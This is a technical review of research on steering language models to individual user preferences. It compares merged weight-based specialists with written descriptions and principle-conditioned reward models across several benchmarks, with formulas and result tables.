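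This rules out copying, but ROUGE-L measures wording, not meaning. "Explain in simple words for a child" and "use plain language suited to a young reader" express nearly the same preference, but they share only the word "a" and score 0.13. "Give the answer before the explanation" and "give the explanation before the answer" are opposites and score 0.67. A test can therefore score low even if it is full of familiar preferences in new words.

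That is likely because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test messages in much the same way as the training messages, with one value from each of the same four dimensions. For example, a test message might describe a reader who knows the basics of beekeeping. That detail may be new, but the training data contain thousands of other messages about what the reader already knows. Janus had to handle new values on familiar dimensions, much as a weight-steered model handles a new weighting inside the simplex, though Janus's training covered a far larger range of preferences. Researchers could test a new kind of preference by leaving a whole dimension, such as the reader's background knowledge, out of training and then giving the model messages that include it.

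Some wishes are missing from both training and test. Lee and colleagues put a harmlessness value in every message as a safety measure, so no message gives harmlessness zero weight. A user of a weight-steered model can set that weight to zero. The student's wish is a borderline case. "Interactive" is one of the hand-written values for format, so the data may well contain messages close to hers. But holding back an answer goes against Janus's training on complete written answers, and its replies are longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

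A further problem is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training messages and answers, the test messages, the reference answers and the scoring guides, and then judged the results. Janus learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers are about as long as the reference answers, so the judge may score them higher for either resemblance. This bias can't be overwhelming, because the judge ranked LLaMA 3 70B Instruct slightly above GPT-4 Turbo itself.

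The best argument for Lee and colleagues' result is that people checked the test and also preferred Janus, but both checks have weaknesses. The annotators approved 70% of the reference answers, but found that 23.7% answered the request without following the system message and 6.3% were poor. They also judged 22.8% of the scoring guides inadequate. The researchers removed only 2.5% of the items, so in many of the rest, the answer that the judge treats as worth a 5 does not follow the system message. These items reward generic answers and make steering harder to detect.

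In the comparisons between models, the annotators saw GPT-4 Turbo's reference answer and scoring guides, so their judgements were not independent of that model. They were Korean undergraduates judging on behalf of imagined users. Still, they preferred Janus to Mistral 7B Instruct by a wide margin, which is hard to attribute entirely to a quirk of one judge.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

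Proprietary models could already follow detailed system messages in 2024, and researchers now set harder problems. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, test whether a model can apply information about a user to a subject the user has never mentioned. Their benchmark, RealPref, appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised.

RealPref has 100 invented users with ten original preferences each. A model receives a user's past conversations, in which these preferences come up, and then a question that it can answer well only if it takes one of them into account. Each user also has three generalized preferences, which never come up in the conversations but can be inferred from the original ones. For example, one user likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up, and finds fine dining restrictive. GPT-4.1 inferred that she prefers independent films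 to formulaic blockbusters, and the researchers checked such inferences by hand. The test question is a request about films that doesn't mention her taste.

Guo and colleagues ran this test on seven models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. On 100 answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with those of human judges. The seven models did worse on the generalized preferences than on the original ones.

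Five of the seven models did much better when one added sentence told them to recall the preferences in the conversation history and give an answer that fits them. With this reminder, they scored higher on generalized preferences than they had on original preferences without it. Evidently they could make many of the inferences but didn't do so without the reminder. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but stayed below the scores they had on original preferences without the reminder. The comparison doesn't show that the reminder closes the gap between original and generalized preferences for any model, because it would probably raise scores on the original preferences too.

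Users in this test never stated even their original preferences. They revealed them through experiences spread over several sessions, such as trying a gym, giving up and then enjoying a dance class, so the result does not show a failure to follow instructions. A model needs one inference to get an original preference right and at least two for a generalized preference. If each inference succeeded 80% of the time, the model would be right 80% of the time with one inference and 64% with two, even though the second was no harder than the first. The correct answer is also less certain for generalized preferences. Someone who likes unusual hotels may still love blockbuster films, and a cautious assistant might reasonably not guess.

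Models do better when users state a preference directly. In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a history of about 142,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added the five most relevant exchanges to the question. The model scored 4.45 out of 5 for awareness when the user had stated the preference in one sentence, and 3.70 when it had to infer the preference from her experiences. With a memory system that summarizes past conversations, the scores were 4.48 and 4.29. Because the preferences were deliberately unusual, this is reasonable evidence that a current model can notice a new preference that a user has stated. However, the awareness score mostly rewards mentioning the preference, which is easier than satisfying it.

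A model can lose track of even a clearly stated preference in a long conversation. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell steadily as Guo and colleagues lengthened the history from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and fell further when unrelated conversations came between the preference and the question. A rewarded soup does not have this weakness, because the user's weights are built into the model's parameters, where the length of the history doesn't affect them. For a text-steered model, repeating the description close to each request is an easy precaution.

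### Prompting against two other ways of steering

If a model already has the relevant behaviour, a description may be enough to bring it out, and more elaborate methods may add little. Manev (July 2026) gives an example in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*. A model's answers can depend on the language of the question. Asked about a public figure with two citizenships, for instance, it may favour one country in English and another in Spanish. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answer English questions as it would if they were asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

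One method, persona prompting, gives the model a short instruction to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in a given country.

Another was activation steering, which changes the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. Manev paired answers that the model favours in the target language, c⁺, with answers it favours in English, c⁻. At a chosen layer L, the steering vector is the average difference in the network's internal state between the two:

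v = average of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

where a(p, c) is the state at layer L for prompt p and answer c. While the model generates its answer, the method adds v, times a chosen multiplier, to the state at that layer. Manev tried all 48 layers and 15 multipliers to find the best setting for each language.

The third was a DPO adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on the same pairs, with c⁺ as the chosen answer and c⁻ as the rejected one.

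On held-out factual questions, all three methods usually moved the answers towards the target language. In one version of the German test, the distance between the two sets of answers, which is 0 when they match, was 0.524 without any steering. It fell to 0.396 with prompting, 0.436 with activation steering and 0.458 with the adapter.

Manev then tested whether the change carried over to everyday habits. The test has 50 scenarios in English for each country, each with two options. For Spain, one choice is between dinner at about 7 p.m. and dinner at about 10 p.m. The table shows how often the model chose the option typical of the target country.

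| Method | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 46% | 32% | 20% | 32.7% |
| Persona prompt | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86.0% |
| Activation steering | 46% | 32% | 22% | 33.3% |
| DPO adapter | 44% | 32% | 22% | 32.7% |

Prompting transferred almost completely, while activation steering and the adapter did not transfer at all. Prompting also had little effect on ordinary facts that needed no correction. Activation steering disturbed those facts about five times as much as prompting did, and the adapter disturbed them least. Manev concludes that the problem is at least partly one of selection, meaning that the model has the knowledge but does not use it by default. This fits the exact solution from earlier, in which a sentence in the prompt can raise the reference probability of a reply the model can already write.

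The comparison was uneven, however, because the persona prompt includes the country's name and an instruction to answer from its perspective, which is what the scenarios test. The steering vector and the adapter had to capture that perspective from facts about capitals, occupations and citizenship. The gap may therefore reflect the information each method received as much as how it works.

Another of Manev's results supports this reading. When the adapter learned from the everyday scenarios instead of the facts, its factual answers moved closer to the target language in all nine settings, though the shift was statistically significant in only two. Training on broader examples can evidently produce some transfer. The comparison of the three methods also covered only one model and three target languages, and the questions in its transfer test concerned national habits, some of them stereotypes,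 rather than the values of individual users.

Manev's results do not show that a written description works better than a weight vector, because neither activation steering nor the DPO adapter lets a user divide her priorities among several trained rewards, as a weight vector does. A steering vector is a direction in the network's internal state, and its multiplier sets how far to push in that direction. The DPO adapter resembles a single model from a rewarded soup, trained for one preference and never mixed with others.

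## How well do weights and text handle new combinations of known preferences?

Users often want several things at once, and developers cannot train for every combination. Three qualities with two options each give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. A steering method is much more useful if a model that has learned each preference separately can satisfy them together.

### Why preferences may not add up

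Some preferences conflict. No answer can be both as brief and as thorough as possible, so a request for a brief and thorough answer is ambiguous. The user might want a medium-length answer, or one sentence followed by the details.

In other combinations, one preference changes what the other means. The father in the earlier example asked for a full explanation of the reactions between cleaning products, for his ten-year-old. A thorough answer for a chemist has equations and concentrations. A thorough answer for a child covers what each product does, why the gas hurts and what to do about it, all in plain words. Suppose one reward model learned thoroughness from answers for adults, another learned to recognize text that suits children, and they score three replies as follows:

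| Reply | Thorough | Suits a child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook account | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| One-line warning in simple words | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Full explanation in simple words | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The father wants the full explanation in simple words, but no weighting on the simplex ranks it first. It beats the warning only if thoroughness has a weight above 0.6, and it beats the textbook account only if that weight is below 0.5. His reward has the form

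u(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + i(x, y)

where the interaction i(x, y) is the part that depends on both preferences together. If the trained axes cannot express i, the combination is an off-axis preference, even though each of its parts has an axis of its own.

*CLIPer* (2026) explicitly makes the opposite assumption, that preferences are independent. It trains one classifier per preference and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability that a text satisfies all of them. Ten classifiers therefore cover all 1,024 possible subsets of ten preferences. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per preference, so the method has no term for interactions between preferences.

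Merging parameters can also weaken each preference. In the earlier approximate calculation, a merged model follows the weighted average of its specialists' rewards. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response scores 0.5 higher than another on one reward, while the two responses score equally on the other two rewards. The specialist for the first reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 148, but an equal average of the three specialists multiplies them by only about 5. A developer can instead add the specialists' changes at full strength, but that usually moves the parameters further from the starting model, where the calculation is less reliable.

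A written description can state directly how preferences interact, as in "be thorough by a ten-year-old's standards", but the model may follow one part of the description and neglect another.

### Personalized Soups

The closest direct comparison of the two approaches dates from 2023. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, wrote six preferences in three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | Options |
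| --- | --- |
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil can understand it, or only a PhD student in the field can |
| Informativeness | Concise, or very informative |
| Style | Friendly and funny, or unfriendly |

A simulated user picked one option from each of three pairs, which gives eight combinations. For the training comparisons, GPT-4 chose the response that better fitted a single preference, and a reward model learned from these choices. The language model was Tulu-7B, an early open model.

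Jang and colleagues trained one model on all eight combinations. Each prompt contained three written preferences, and the reward was the average of three scores, one per preference. They also trained six specialist models, each on a single preference, and made each merged model by averaging the parameters of the three specialists that matched a user's preferences. The merged models were therefore not trained on any of the combinations.

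The test used 50 prompts with each of the eight combinations, or 400 comparisons for every pair of methods. GPT-4 compared two answers on each of the three preferences in turn. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the sign of the total decided the comparison. An answer that won on two preferences and lost on the third therefore won overall. The *aggregated win rate* is

wins / (wins + losses)

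with overall ties left out. Crowdworkers judged a smaller set of 240 comparisons per pair of methods. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-7B without preferences | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Supervised training on single preferences | 52.99% | 52.20% |
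| Trained on all eight combinations | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Merged specialists | 55.23% | 55.29% |

The merged models did best when GPT-4 was the judge, but the model trained on the combinations did best when people judged. In a direct comparison between the two, the merged models won 53.04% of decided cases according to GPT-4 and 43.79% according to people.

Neither direct result is clearly different from a draw. GPT-4 decided 328 comparisons and people decided 153, so the margins of error are about 5 and 8 percentage points. The true margins are probably wider, because the same 50 prompts recur in every combination. The counts for each combination also make the reversal look less dramatic:

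| Combination | GPT-4: merged–trained | People: merged–trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary, concise, friendly | 19–25 | 9–16 |
| Elementary, concise, unfriendly | 24–18 | 15–7 |
| Elementary, informative, friendly | 25–17 | 11–9 |
| Elementary, informative, unfriendly | 21–23 | 2–8 |
| Expert, concise, friendly | 20–19 | 7–14 |
| Expert, concise, unfriendly | 25–10 | 7–10 |
| Expert, informative, friendly | 23–18 | 13–11 |
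| Expert, informative, unfriendly | 17–24 | 3–11 |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers favoured the same method in six of the eight combinations and disagreed on the two that were both expert and concise. Without those two, GPT-4 favoured the merged models by 129 to 125. The two methods therefore seem to have performed about equally well, which is a good result for merging because the other model had trained on every combination in the test.

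The comparison with plain prompting is less fair because Jang and colleagues chose each trained model's checkpoint by its average reward on the same 50 test prompts, and the untrained model had no checkpoints to choose from. For several pairs of methods, the win rates from human evaluation also differ between the summary and the detailed counts. The merged models beat plain prompting 62.50% of the time in the summary and about 55% in the counts. The direct comparison between merging and training on the combinations is the same in both.

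More seriously, the test cannot detect interactions between preferences. A judge asked only which answer is more informative has no reason to consider what a child would find informative. For example, one test prompt asks for an explanation of the disease sarcoidosis. If the user wants an answer that is both elementary and informative, a technical answer might win on informativeness and a simple one on matching the user's level of expertise, but the test has no separate score for how well an answer does both. The prompted model's training reward has the same limitation because it averages three separate scores.

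Published samples suggest the merged models sometimes satisfied neither preference. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the elementary, concise and friendly model ended its answer with "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" The elementary, informative and sarcastic model gave two plain sentences that were neither informative nor sarcastic. These are answers to one prompt from a small, old model, so they do not show how often this happens.

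Jang and colleagues could also have made the comparison fairer by training the prompted model on six of the combinations and testing it on the other two. The only text-steered models they tested on the combinations without first training on them were the plain prompting baseline and the model with supervised training on single preferences. Every system message for Janus combined four values, so its test presumably included many new combinations, but it did not separate new combinations of known values from new values.

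### Adding "sassy" and "sarcastic"

Jang and colleagues then added two style preferences, sassy and sarcastic. This made 16 combinations of two levels of expertise, two of informativeness and four styles. They retrained the prompted model on all 16. For merging, they trained two new specialists and reused the old ones. The merged models won 59.06% of decided comparisons across the 16 combinations, with GPT-4 as the only judge.

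This experiment tests how easily a developer can extend the system. It does not show that merging generalizes to a preference outside the training axes, because each new preference got its own model before testing. "Sarcastic" became a new training axis, so only its combinations with expertise and informativeness were new.

The number of specialists grows linearly with the number of preferences, while the number of combinations grows exponentially, so Jang and colleagues argue that merging specialists scales much better than training a prompted model. They assume that a prompted model must train on every combination, but did not test this.

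A description may also remove much of the need for a new specialist. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B to serve students who, much like the chemistry student, want a tutor who asks questions and lets them reason. Among simulated students who wanted this kind of teaching, 73.5% of replies contained no complaint with the ordinary model, compared with 84.1% with the adapter and 82.5% when the model instead got a one-sentence description of the teaching style. The description did almost as well as the adapter even though a small network had to guess from the conversation which of two teaching styles to describe.

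### Better proportions

Shen, Xia and colleagues, who include one of the Personalized Soups researchers, mainly studied two pairs of preferences: warm or impersonal, and concise or thorough. They trained one adapter for each preference on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and combined adapters only after training. They then compared three ways of combining the adapters against a model given descriptions of both preferences in its prompt, using 100 validation requests that each expressed two preferences. A separate language model, gpt-6-luna, judged the answers.

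| Way of mixing | Win rate against prompting | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the two adapters at full strength | 39% | 30–48% |
| Average them | 50% | 42–59% |
| Tuned proportions, including the opposite adapters | 70% | 62–78% |

For a warm and concise answer, the tuned mixture gives the warm and concise adapters weights of 0.75 each and the impersonal and thorough adapters weights of −0.25 each. The negative weights put the mixture outside the simplex.

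A simplified calculation suggests why subtraction helps. Suppose all four adapters learn a common change s, for example a general improvement in answers, and opposed adapters otherwise learn exact opposites. The warm and impersonal adapters are then s + v and s − v, and the concise and thorough ones are s + k and s − k. The three ways of mixing give

- adding: 2s + v + k
- averaging: s + v/2 + k/2
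- tuned proportions: s + v + k

Adding the two weight vectors counts their common change twice, and averaging them halves each preference. The tuned proportions keep the common change and both preferences at full strength, at least for this pair. For pairs with "thorough", Shen, Xia and colleagues cut the voice preference to a quarter of its strength because that worked better in validation.

They chose that reduction using half of the same 100 requests, so the 70% figure is somewhat optimistic. On new requests, they compared each mixture with the two adapters that went into it, counting ties as half a win:

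| Mixture | Against the voice adapter alone | Against the length adapter alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

Two of the four mixtures clearly beat both of the adapters they combined. The warm and thorough mixture was no better than the thorough adapter alone, perhaps because it kept so little of the warm voice. The impersonal and concise mixture was little better than either of its adapters, possibly because a concise answer already leaves out most small talk.

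Evidence that mixing beats prompting on new combinations is thin. Shen, Xia and colleagues compared only one mixture, impersonal and thorough, separately with prompting on new requests. It won 56% of the time, with an interval from 44% to 68%. Their full system beat prompting 61.7% of the time over all 499 test requests, but about half of those requests expressed a single preference. When three volunteers judged 96 of these comparisons, the system won 56.3% of the time, with a margin of error of about nine points. Every request also stated its preferences in words, such as "Keep it friendly and short, please!", so the model had text instructions as well as the mixtures.

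### Mixing dozens of specialists

Interference is likely to get worse as the number of specialists grows. Part of it comes from how developers merge adapters. A common type, called LoRA, stores its change to a matrix of parameters as a product BA of two smaller matrices. If a developer averages the Bs and the As of two adapters separately, the merged change is

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Neither specialist learned the last two products. With 20 adapters, the specialists learned 20 of the 400 products. The other 380 mix matrices from different adapters, though they do less harm if the adapters have similar matrices. Shen, Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by adding each adapter's complete weight change. *Personality Vector* (2025) lists other methods for reducing interference, such as TIES-Merging and DARE.

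Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, tested merging on a larger scale, with 29 specialists for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories, each trained on one reward. Simulated users picked one output from each pair, and the method estimated each user's weights from these choices and used those weights as the mixing proportions. Some users had preferences that the reward set did not explicitly include. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the personalized mixture won after 100 and 500 choices per user.

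| Compared with | Summaries | Captions | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal mixture of all specialists | 91.7 / 88.4 | 77.1 / 78.7 | 64.3 / 76.1 |
| Original model with written principles | 63.9 / 73.2 | 50.2 / 60.3 | 52.0 / 61.0 |
| Equal mixture with written principles | 74.4 / 88.6 | 48.2 / 59.5 | 44.0 / 52.6 |
| Mixture with weights guessed from a description | 59.6 / 81.9 | 72.0 / 76.2 | 58.9 / 72.4 |

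With 100 choices, personalized merging and written principles performed about equally well on captions. Written principles combined with the equal mixture did slightly better on stories, and merging did better on summaries. With 500 choices, merging did better on all three tasks.

The written principles were a weak form of text steering, however, because a language model inferred them from the same choices, and any misunderstanding of the user went into the system message. The judge already had a written description of what each simulated user liked, but Shen, Wu and colleagues did not try giving it to the model that wrote the outputs. They did give it to another language model to guess the weights, and the resulting mixtures did worse than those based on choices. So even a description of what the user wants can be hard to translate into weights for 16 or more rewards.

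Merging also did worse than training a model for each user. An ordinary DPO model trained on one user's 100 choices won about 92% of decided comparisons against the mixture on captions, about 62% on summaries and about 64% on stories. This mixture of 21 specialists evidently missed something the captioning users wanted, but the results do not show whether the rewards failed to cover it or the merge lost it. Some of the loss may be due to the merge, because Shen, Wu and colleagues averaged the two LoRA matrices separately. A variant that added the complete weight changes and allowed negative proportions beat their method in all three tasks with 100 choices, although it also estimated the proportions differently.

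### Long lists of preferences in text

Listing many preferences in text creates a different problem, because the model must work out which ones matter for the current request. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with reward models and with language models acting as judges. Each model read a user profile and chose which of two answers the user would prefer.

Crossing 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences produced 288 user profiles. The values came from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about subjects such as religion, family and immigration. A full profile contained about 200 value statements and four style statements, which covered length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote answers expressing opposite values, then rewrote them in different styles.

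Given the full profile, the best of the six models chose correctly less than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%. The drop suggests that models are much better at applying a preference than at finding it among 200 others.

The 99% figure largely reflects how the test conversations were selected, though. Ghate and colleagues kept only those in which GPT-4.1 made every choice correctly when given just the relevant information. The six models in the main test included the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini but not GPT-4.1, so some of the gap may come from using weaker models. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and the Google model ran with reasoning turned off. Asking GPT-4.1-Mini to reason step by step before choosing raised its accuracy by five or six points when the profile contained values, so better reasoning may close part of the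 gap.

In the result most relevant to composition, all six models favoured an answer that matched the user's preferred style over one that matched her values when the prompt did not say which mattered more. The gap averaged about 33 percentage points. The long list of values does not explain this bias, because it remained when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four value statements, at least one of them relevant, and four style statements.

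A devout user who likes short answers would presumably prefer a long answer that respects her faith to a short one that dismisses it. The models tended to choose the short one. The test only had them choose between finished answers, so a model that writes its own might satisfy both preferences. Accuracy improved further when the prompt stated the correct priority between values and style. A weight vector always includes such a priority, but a user writing a description may leave it out.

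## Can a written description add a new objective to a multi-objective system?

Several designs keep an explicit list of objectives, as weight-steered models do, but describe each one in words. The student would add an objective by writing another line, such as "Teaching: ask leading questions and hold back the answer", without anyone having to collect comparisons for it.

Some part of the system still has to turn the written description into behaviour. In the designs below, that part is a model that rewrites answers, a reward model that scores them, or a network that generates changes to the parameters. Each has had some success with new descriptions, mostly when the descriptions resembled those in training.

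### Rewriting answers to fit a list

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate model to edit the answers of other models. (Meta-Aligner, the 2026 method that proposes weights for each prompt, is different.) The editing model was trained on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for each objective that marks one answer as better or the two as equal.

For each pair of answers to a question, an algorithm finds the objectives on which the second answer is better. It builds a prompt that contains the question, the first answer and short descriptions of those objectives, and instructs the model to improve the first answer on them. The second answer is the training target. If the first answer is better on other objectives, the algorithm also builds an example for those objectives with the two answers swapped.

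In one training pair, someone asks which Asian country the assistant likes. The first answer picks Kolkata or Xi'an, and the second picks Thailand and Japan. The second scores higher on helpfulness (0.37 to 0.12) and harmlessness (2.17 to 2.15), and the first scores higher on humour (0.43 to 0.29). The model therefore learns to turn the first answer into the second when the prompt lists helpfulness and harmlessness, and to do the reverse when it lists humour. Training doesn't use the size of these differences, so a lead of 0.02 on harmlessness counts as much as a lead of 0.25 on helpfulness.

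Training lowers the average of

−log δ(y | x, y₀, O)

where δ is the rewriting model, x the question, y₀ the weaker answer, O the list of descriptions and y the stronger answer. When the system is in use, another model writes the draft y₀. MetaAligner doesn't need that model's parameters, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

MetaAligner accepts any written description of an objective, but the user can only include or omit each objective, not weight one at 0.7 and another at 0.3. RiC's prompts do include a number for each objective, but each objective needs a trained reward model.

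### Six new objectives

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested new descriptions on versions of MetaAligner trained on four objectives: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The models rewrote LLaMA2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 questions. The researchers then added six new objectives to the list, one at a time. The last column below gives the trained objective whose written description is closest to that of each new objective.

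| New objective | What it asks for | Nearest trained objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Facts and details, no vague arguments | Helpfulness |
| Factual | Correct statements, nothing invented | Honesty, truthfulness |
| Fair | Different points of view | Truthfulness |
| Readable | Easy for a layperson | None |
| Repeat | No point made twice | None |
| Length | Concise, nothing redundant | None |

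GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset, on one objective at a time. The win rate is the share of all comparisons that the evaluated answers won, so ties lower it.

Adding the description raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter version by 25.17 points for "specific", 17.5 for "readable" and 14.5 for "factual". Its average win rate across the six objectives reached 48.5%, and the 13-billion version's reached 61.25%. The smallest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved little on most objectives.

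The win rates for the trained objectives held roughly steady as new objectives were added, and generally stayed above those for the new ones. The clearest losses were among the new objectives, where adding "fair" lowered the win rates for "readable" and "factual" in the two larger versions. Yang, Liu and colleagues show these losses only in a chart, so their size is hard to judge.

Some of the gains could come from better answers in general. When MetaAligner rewrote answers for instruction following alone, the answers also scored higher on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. But as the researchers added objectives to the list, each new one's win rate jumped when they included its description. This is good evidence that the model uses the description.

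The result is weaker evidence about preferences far from the trained ones. "Factual" nearly restates two trained objectives. "Readable" is a better test, and the 7-billion-parameter version passed it. The smaller versions did badly on "length", perhaps because the trained objectives tend to favour fuller answers. All six descriptions name qualities that most readers would want in any answer, unlike a preference for replies that hold back the answer, which can look unhelpful. The researchers could easily have run a harder test using humour, since these versions had not been trained on it and a reward model for it was already available.

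Another concern is that GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for the training data and GPT-4 Turbo scored the results. On instruction following, the 13-billion-parameter version raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 40 points. This gain is surprisingly large for an editor built on Llama 2, and some of it may reflect a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

A simpler alternative is to ask the original model to improve its own answer. When LLaMA2-Chat-70B did this, its win rates on the four objectives MetaAligner was trained on averaged 57.8%, compared with 63.9% when the 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner edited the answers. (The published average of 55.05% does not match the four individual figures.) The comparison covers only these objectives, where MetaAligner should have its largest advantage, and newer models follow instructions much better than Llama 2.

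In this design, the rewriting model has to generalize. If it misreads the student's line, the error goes directly into the answer she gets, with no score to indicate it. But the error affects only that answer, which she can compare with the draft.

### Reward models that take a principle

Another approach makes the reward model flexible and leaves the writing model unchanged. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a written principle, a prompt and a list of replies. It writes out its reasoning, then scores each reply from 1 to 5 and ranks the replies by how well they follow the principle.

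The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as a preference for plain language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. Four large language models scored the replies, and an algorithm extracted the rankings that most of the models agreed on. For the test set, two people also checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

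They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here each output was a whole evaluation, and its reward depended mostly on how well it matched the agreed scores and ranking. The table shows how often each model ordered two replies correctly under the held-out principles.

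| Model | Correct order |
| --- | --- |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The first row matters most for judging generalization because it shows that a model that never saw a principle was still right about two thirds of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the principles account for only about 14.5 points of RewardAnything's score. The model probably beat guessing because the researchers told ten models of differing ability to follow the same principle, and a stronger model is likely both to follow it better and to write a better answer overall. Pairs in which each reply followed a different principle would have better tested how well a model reads principles.

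Still, 14.5 points is a real gain on principles that were not in training. The gain depends on the training method, since supervised training on the same data gave 62.3%, worse than no training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the supervised model had memorized its examples. When they turned off the written reasoning, RewardAnything's accuracy dropped to 73.9%.

The held-out principles came from the same authors and the same five categories as the training principles, so most are probably new values on familiar dimensions, like the test messages for Janus.

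Yu and colleagues also varied how a principle ranks accuracy and length, using a benchmark in which correct but short replies compete with wrong but detailed ones. RewardAnything chose the correct reply 82.5% of the time when the principle mentioned only accuracy, and 81.6% when length was a tie-breaker. It did notably worse when the principle gave the two equal importance. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to confusion over unclear priorities. But a user who values both equally should sometimes prefer the long wrong reply, so part of the drop may be correct behaviour that the benchmark counts as error. Either way, a user who adds an objective in words also has to say how it ranks against the others.

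### Reward models that take examples

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put example comparisons into the prompt of a reward model called ICRM. ICRM's parameters stay unchanged, and it has no fixed list of axes, whereas the methods covered earlier fit a new user's weights on fixed axes.

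ICRM gives each reply a utility u and a confidence s, both of which depend on the examples. For two replies, it computes

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂)

τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1

where softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ), which is always positive. As in the Bradley-Terry model, μ is the predicted probability that the first reply wins. The second number, τ, measures how much evidence stands behind the prediction. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ.

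Training pushes μ towards 1 when the first reply is the one that people chose. It also penalizes the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With N examples in the prompt, the penalty has weight λ / N. The loss for one comparison is then lowest at

μ = (1 + N / λ) / (2 + N / λ)

At λ = 0.1, the loss favours a predicted probability of about 0.917 with one example and 0.994 with sixteen. This probability rises with more examples but never reaches 1.

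On a standard benchmark of reply quality, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored 70.2% with no examples, so for ordinary preferences the examples mostly bring ICRM up to that model's accuracy.

ICRM's advantage appears when the preference changes. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples, so that the more harmful or dishonest reply was marked as the better one. With enough examples, ICRM followed the reversed preference in up to 89% of new comparisons. They also mixed examples that favoured answering with examples that favoured refusing, and the mix worked much like a weight vector. As the share favouring answers rose, ICRM became more accurate on prompts that deserved an answer and less accurate on prompts that deserved a refusal.

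These tests show that ICRM uses its examples, but reversing harmlessness is closer to giving a known axis a negative weight than to adding a new axis. Examples can also be ambiguous. If the student picks leading questions over long explanations five times, ICRM may infer that she likes short replies. To correct that inference, she would need an example in which the questions are longer.

### From a new score to new behaviour

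Either kind of reward model could supply the axis that the student's assistant lacks. Write s(x, y) for the score of a reply under her description, rescaled to match the other axes. The weighted reward becomes

w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + w₃s(x, y)

The earlier example has four replies with equal reference probabilities, scores from 0 to 1, and β = 0.1. Suppose the leading questions score 1 on the new axis and the other replies score 0. With weights of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the weighted total is 0.7 for the questions, 0.25 each for the full account and the warning, and 0.2 for the half-answer. The exact solution then gives the questions a probability of about 0.97. No weighting of the original two axes could raise that probability above 0.5.

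The easiest way to use the new score is to pick the best of several replies, as Barreto and colleagues did with their personalized rewards. The student can then change the description or the weights between questions. RewardAnything ranks a whole list in one call, whereas comparing ten replies pair by pair can take 45 calls.

Retraining can make rare replies common. But with GRPO, if no reply in a group asks leading questions, they all score 0 on the new axis and the axis has no effect on that group. If one reply in a thousand asks them, and training uses 2,000 prompts with ten replies each, only about 20 groups would contain such a reply at the starting rate. If training reinforces those few replies, later groups will contain more. The retrained model could then serve as another specialist in a rewarded soup.

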